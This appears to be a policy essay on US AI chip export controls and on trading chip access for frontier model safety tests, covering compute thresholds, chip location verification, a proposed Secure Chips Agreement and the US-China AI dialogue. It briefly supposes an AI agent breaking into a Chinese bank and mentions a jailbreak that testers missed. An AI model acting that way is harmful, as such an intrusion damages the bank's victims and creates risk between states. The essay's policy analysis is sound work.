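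BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It has told companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". BIS's approach risks discouraging data centres from keeping honest records, because operators may now fear that those records will be used against them.

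Banks and host governments also have reasons to check on data centres. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns banks that a delayed licence can threaten a data centre's revenue and the value of their collateral, and suggests writing information rights into loans. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use can help reveal diversion. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about seven megawatts before cooling. If an operator claims to run that many at full load but its site draws only two megawatts, the chips are probably somewhere else.

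### Adding a safety condition

BIS could add model safety conditions to this existing system. A licence could require the data centre to report any customer that uses enough computing power to train a highly capable model. Before releasing the model, the customer would then have to test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and protect its weights.

A data centre operator cannot easily see what its customers are training, but it knows how many chip-hours they use because it bills them by the hour. At 40% of peak speed, an H200 needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. One customer of the Malaysian data centre could use that many chip-hours in about two months by renting all 5,000 chips. BIS could set the reporting limit at 7 million chip-hours and adjust it for faster chips.

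Some of the reports would be false alarms, because the count would include time spent answering users' questions. A developer could also stay below the limit by splitting its work between operators. The customer checks in the November rule would help with this, but not with efficiency gains, which would weaken the limit as they weaken any compute threshold.

The harder problem is who would judge the tests. BIS could adapt its requirements for chip laboratories, which must be independent, competent and American. But a Chinese developer would probably refuse to give an unreleased model to an American tester. It might accept a tester in Singapore or London, or a Chinese one that follows an agreed method, but BIS would find these harder to trust.

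No binding federal rule requires American developers to test their models, so safety conditions would hold a company that rents chips in Malaysia to a stricter standard than one that owns them in Texas. Foreign governments could also object on principle, with good reason, that the conditions are industrial policy in disguise. That objection would lose most of its force if Congress passed a domestic frontier safety law.

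### Chips that report their location

Location verification would let an exporter check where a chip is without visiting it. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took.

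A chip's reply time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up.

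This would make it much harder to smuggle chips unnoticed, unless someone copied a chip's secret key and used it to respond from a different place. It would do little to enforce the November rule, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same response whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. It also wouldn't show whether a model is safe.

Buyers worry that a chip that reports to an American company could also contain a back door or a kill switch. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, and its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers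 could choose to install.

A chip can report its location without having a function that switches it off. Buyers can still reasonably suspect that it has both, because they cannot easily confirm what a manufacturer's software does, and an update could add new functions later. Publishing the code would help, as would letting a neutral company run the servers that check location, since the method needs only a correct clock and a known position.

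The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. If Chinese regulators then banned the software used for these checks, a Chinese buyer could not satisfy both governments, and the exporter would have to cancel the sale. Supporters of a complete ban on chip sales might not mind, but the United States would lose the chance to attach other conditions to the sale, including safety conditions.

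Location checks could also conflict with the protection of model weights. A developer that follows a strict security plan keeps the machines holding its weights as isolated as possible, but a location check requires each chip to answer messages from outside. A gateway that lets through only the signed replies would reduce the risk, although the developer would have to defend the gateway as well.

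### Chips in exchange for domestic regulation

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed applying the bargain to whole countries. Each country would have domestic rules based on computing power, including risk assessments, official approval and reports on how data centres are used. An international agency would certify those rules. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

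Belfield took the idea from nuclear policy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. His plan would give governments that want chips a reason to regulate their own developers. Each government would enforce its own law, so BIS would not have to supervise thousands of foreign companies. The conflict between export rules and safety rules would largely disappear, because access to exports would depend on the safety rules.

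The plan depends on suppliers staying united. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, but China is building its own, and a country that rejected the conditions could turn to Huawei. Stricter safety rules would make that alternative more attractive.

The United States might also fail the test. It imports many of its most advanced chips from Taiwan, and it has no binding federal frontier safety rule for an agency to certify. Belfield's plan would work better for the United States after something like the FRONTIER Act had passed. Until then, the country would find it hard to defend demanding that others regulate first.

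The November rule contains a small part of this idea. When an exporter applies to send chips to one of the five added countries, officials will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the export-control system. So a country can already earn better access, but only by regulating exports well. BIS could add frontier safety to the list of considerations.

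### Guarantees for allies

Allies want a promise that the United States will not suddenly cut them off, as it did with Fable 5 in June. The Diffusion Rule gave 18 allies and partners easier access to chips, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among them. The rule would have treated a data centre in Germany differently from one in Poland, even though both countries are in the EU's single market.

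Perkins Coie explains that a government outside that group could double its country's quota, from about 50,000 chips to about 100,000, by making commitments to the United States. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule ended both arrangements, and Washington has since negotiated each deal separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

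A useful guarantee would cover models as well as chips. For example, the United States could promise that British hospitals, banks and testers would keep access to American models unless an emergency made that impossible, and that it would explain any interruption within a few days. In return, Britain could promise to protect the models, vet the people who handle them and share what it learned from testing.

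It is hard to make such a promise last. BIS can override an ordinary licence exception with an is-informed letter, and a new president can drop an informal understanding. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to reverse, but both take time and political effort. A guarantee also reduces the United States' power to demand new safety measures later. The United States could keep some of that power by making the guarantee depend on periodic reviews, with published criteria that an ally could prepare for.

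### Accepting one another's tests

Governments could also agree to accept the results of one another's safety tests. The European Union and the United States have done this since 1998 for some products, including telecommunications equipment. An approved laboratory on one side can test these products against the other side's requirements. Similarly, an American tester could run the European Commission's chosen tests on an AI model in the United States and send the Commission the scores. The Commission would then have less need to ask for model weights, which an export order might prevent the developer from sending.

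Frontier AI tests are harder to standardise than telephone tests because a model can give a different answer each time. In AISI and CAISI's joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts will fail 35% of the time. If two testing bodies each ran ten attempts, there would therefore be a 45% chance that they reached opposite conclusions about whether the model could complete the attack at all. With 50 attempts each, the chance would fall to about 1%.

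An agreement would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the version of the model, the tools it may use and how hard testers should try to get around its safeguards. It would also need a way to resolve disagreements, such as a joint repeat of the test. It should probably also let both sides run their own tests if they see a specific danger, since Amazon's jailbreak showed that several competent testers can miss the same flaw.

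Governments can accept the same test result and still make different decisions. British and American officials might agree that a model can plan a cyberattack but disagree about whether a bank in a third country should have the model. Agreeing on the result would at least limit their dispute to policy.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

China is the hardest case for any such bargain, because most of the chip controls are meant to restrict it. During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that the next round would take place in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according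 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He indicated that they were still setting up the incident channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

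Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account was less specific, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

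The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent also told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either side offered to exchange chips for safety commitments, or that they discussed the two subjects together.

By early December, the known results were a statement about military decisions, an agreement between the two sides to create a channel, and a plan to compare testing methods. No joint test, common safety standard or binding text was publicly known. These results were modest, but the dialogue was only ten weeks old, and early nuclear arms talks also took years to produce limits.

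The incident channel could be valuable even if the talks achieve nothing else. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. A prompt warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the US government can only warn China about incidents it knows of, and no binding federal rule requires developers to report them, so a federal reporting duty would make the channel more useful.

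Export law could limit how much technical detail the two sides exchange, as it does for testers such as AISI. The governments could start with published tools such as Inspect, which anyone in China can already download.

### Whether to trade chips for safety commitments

The case for trading chips for safety tests is that no American regulator can make DeepSeek or Moonshot test a model, but Chinese developers want more computing power and their government can order them to run tests. China already reviews public AI services before release, so its officials could add tests for catastrophic risks to existing procedures. A shared standard would also address American companies' objection that they cannot slow down because China will not.

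The main argument against a trade is that chips are hard to take back and promises are easy to break. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this matters. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the American lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of a safe outcome is 80%. The United States then gives up half its lead in chips, and both sides promise to keep safety at 0.9. If they keep the promise, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 90%. If the agreement collapses after the chips have arrived, the lead is only 0.2 and the chance falls to 40%. The trade is worth making only if the agreement has at least an 80% chance of lasting:

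(0.8 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8

Few people would put the chance that high today. But the United States could send the chips in ten instalments and require compliance before each one. The first instalment would lower the lead only to 0.38. If the agreement collapsed at that point, the chance of a safe outcome would be 76%, so the first instalment would be worth the risk if the agreement had at least a 29% chance of holding. Each instalment would also give the United States new evidence about whether China was keeping its promise. The figures are invented, but the advantage of small steps does not depend on them.

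A second objection is that China may not want the chips on offer. Its government discouraged laboratories from buying H200s, which the United States had offered without any safety condition, so it is unlikely to accept such conditions to get them. China might value newer chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing power abroad, but those are what American officials least want to supply. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently rule out exporting the most advanced chips to China.

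Safety conditions would also have to compete with other American demands. In 2025 the United States suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed firms in exchange for Chinese rare earths. A shortage of rare earths can hurt manufacturers within weeks, while the benefit of a better biological weapons test may go unnoticed. A president under economic pressure could easily trade access to chips for a more visible benefit than safety.

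Trading chips for safety measures could also reward China for being dangerous. If reckless releases persuaded Washington to offer chips, other governments would learn to delay their own safety rules until they were offered something in return. Offering chips only for measures that go beyond a country's existing law would not solve this, because it would penalise countries that acted early. Belfield's approach is better on this point because every importing country would have to meet the same standard.

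BIS could try a much smaller exchange before any agreement with Beijing. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need licences by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will review their applications case by case. It could approve some on condition that the data centres' largest customers run agreed safety tests before releasing a model, and renew the licences for a few months at a time. If a customer broke the condition, BIS could let the licence expire, which would end the service without the need to recover any chips.
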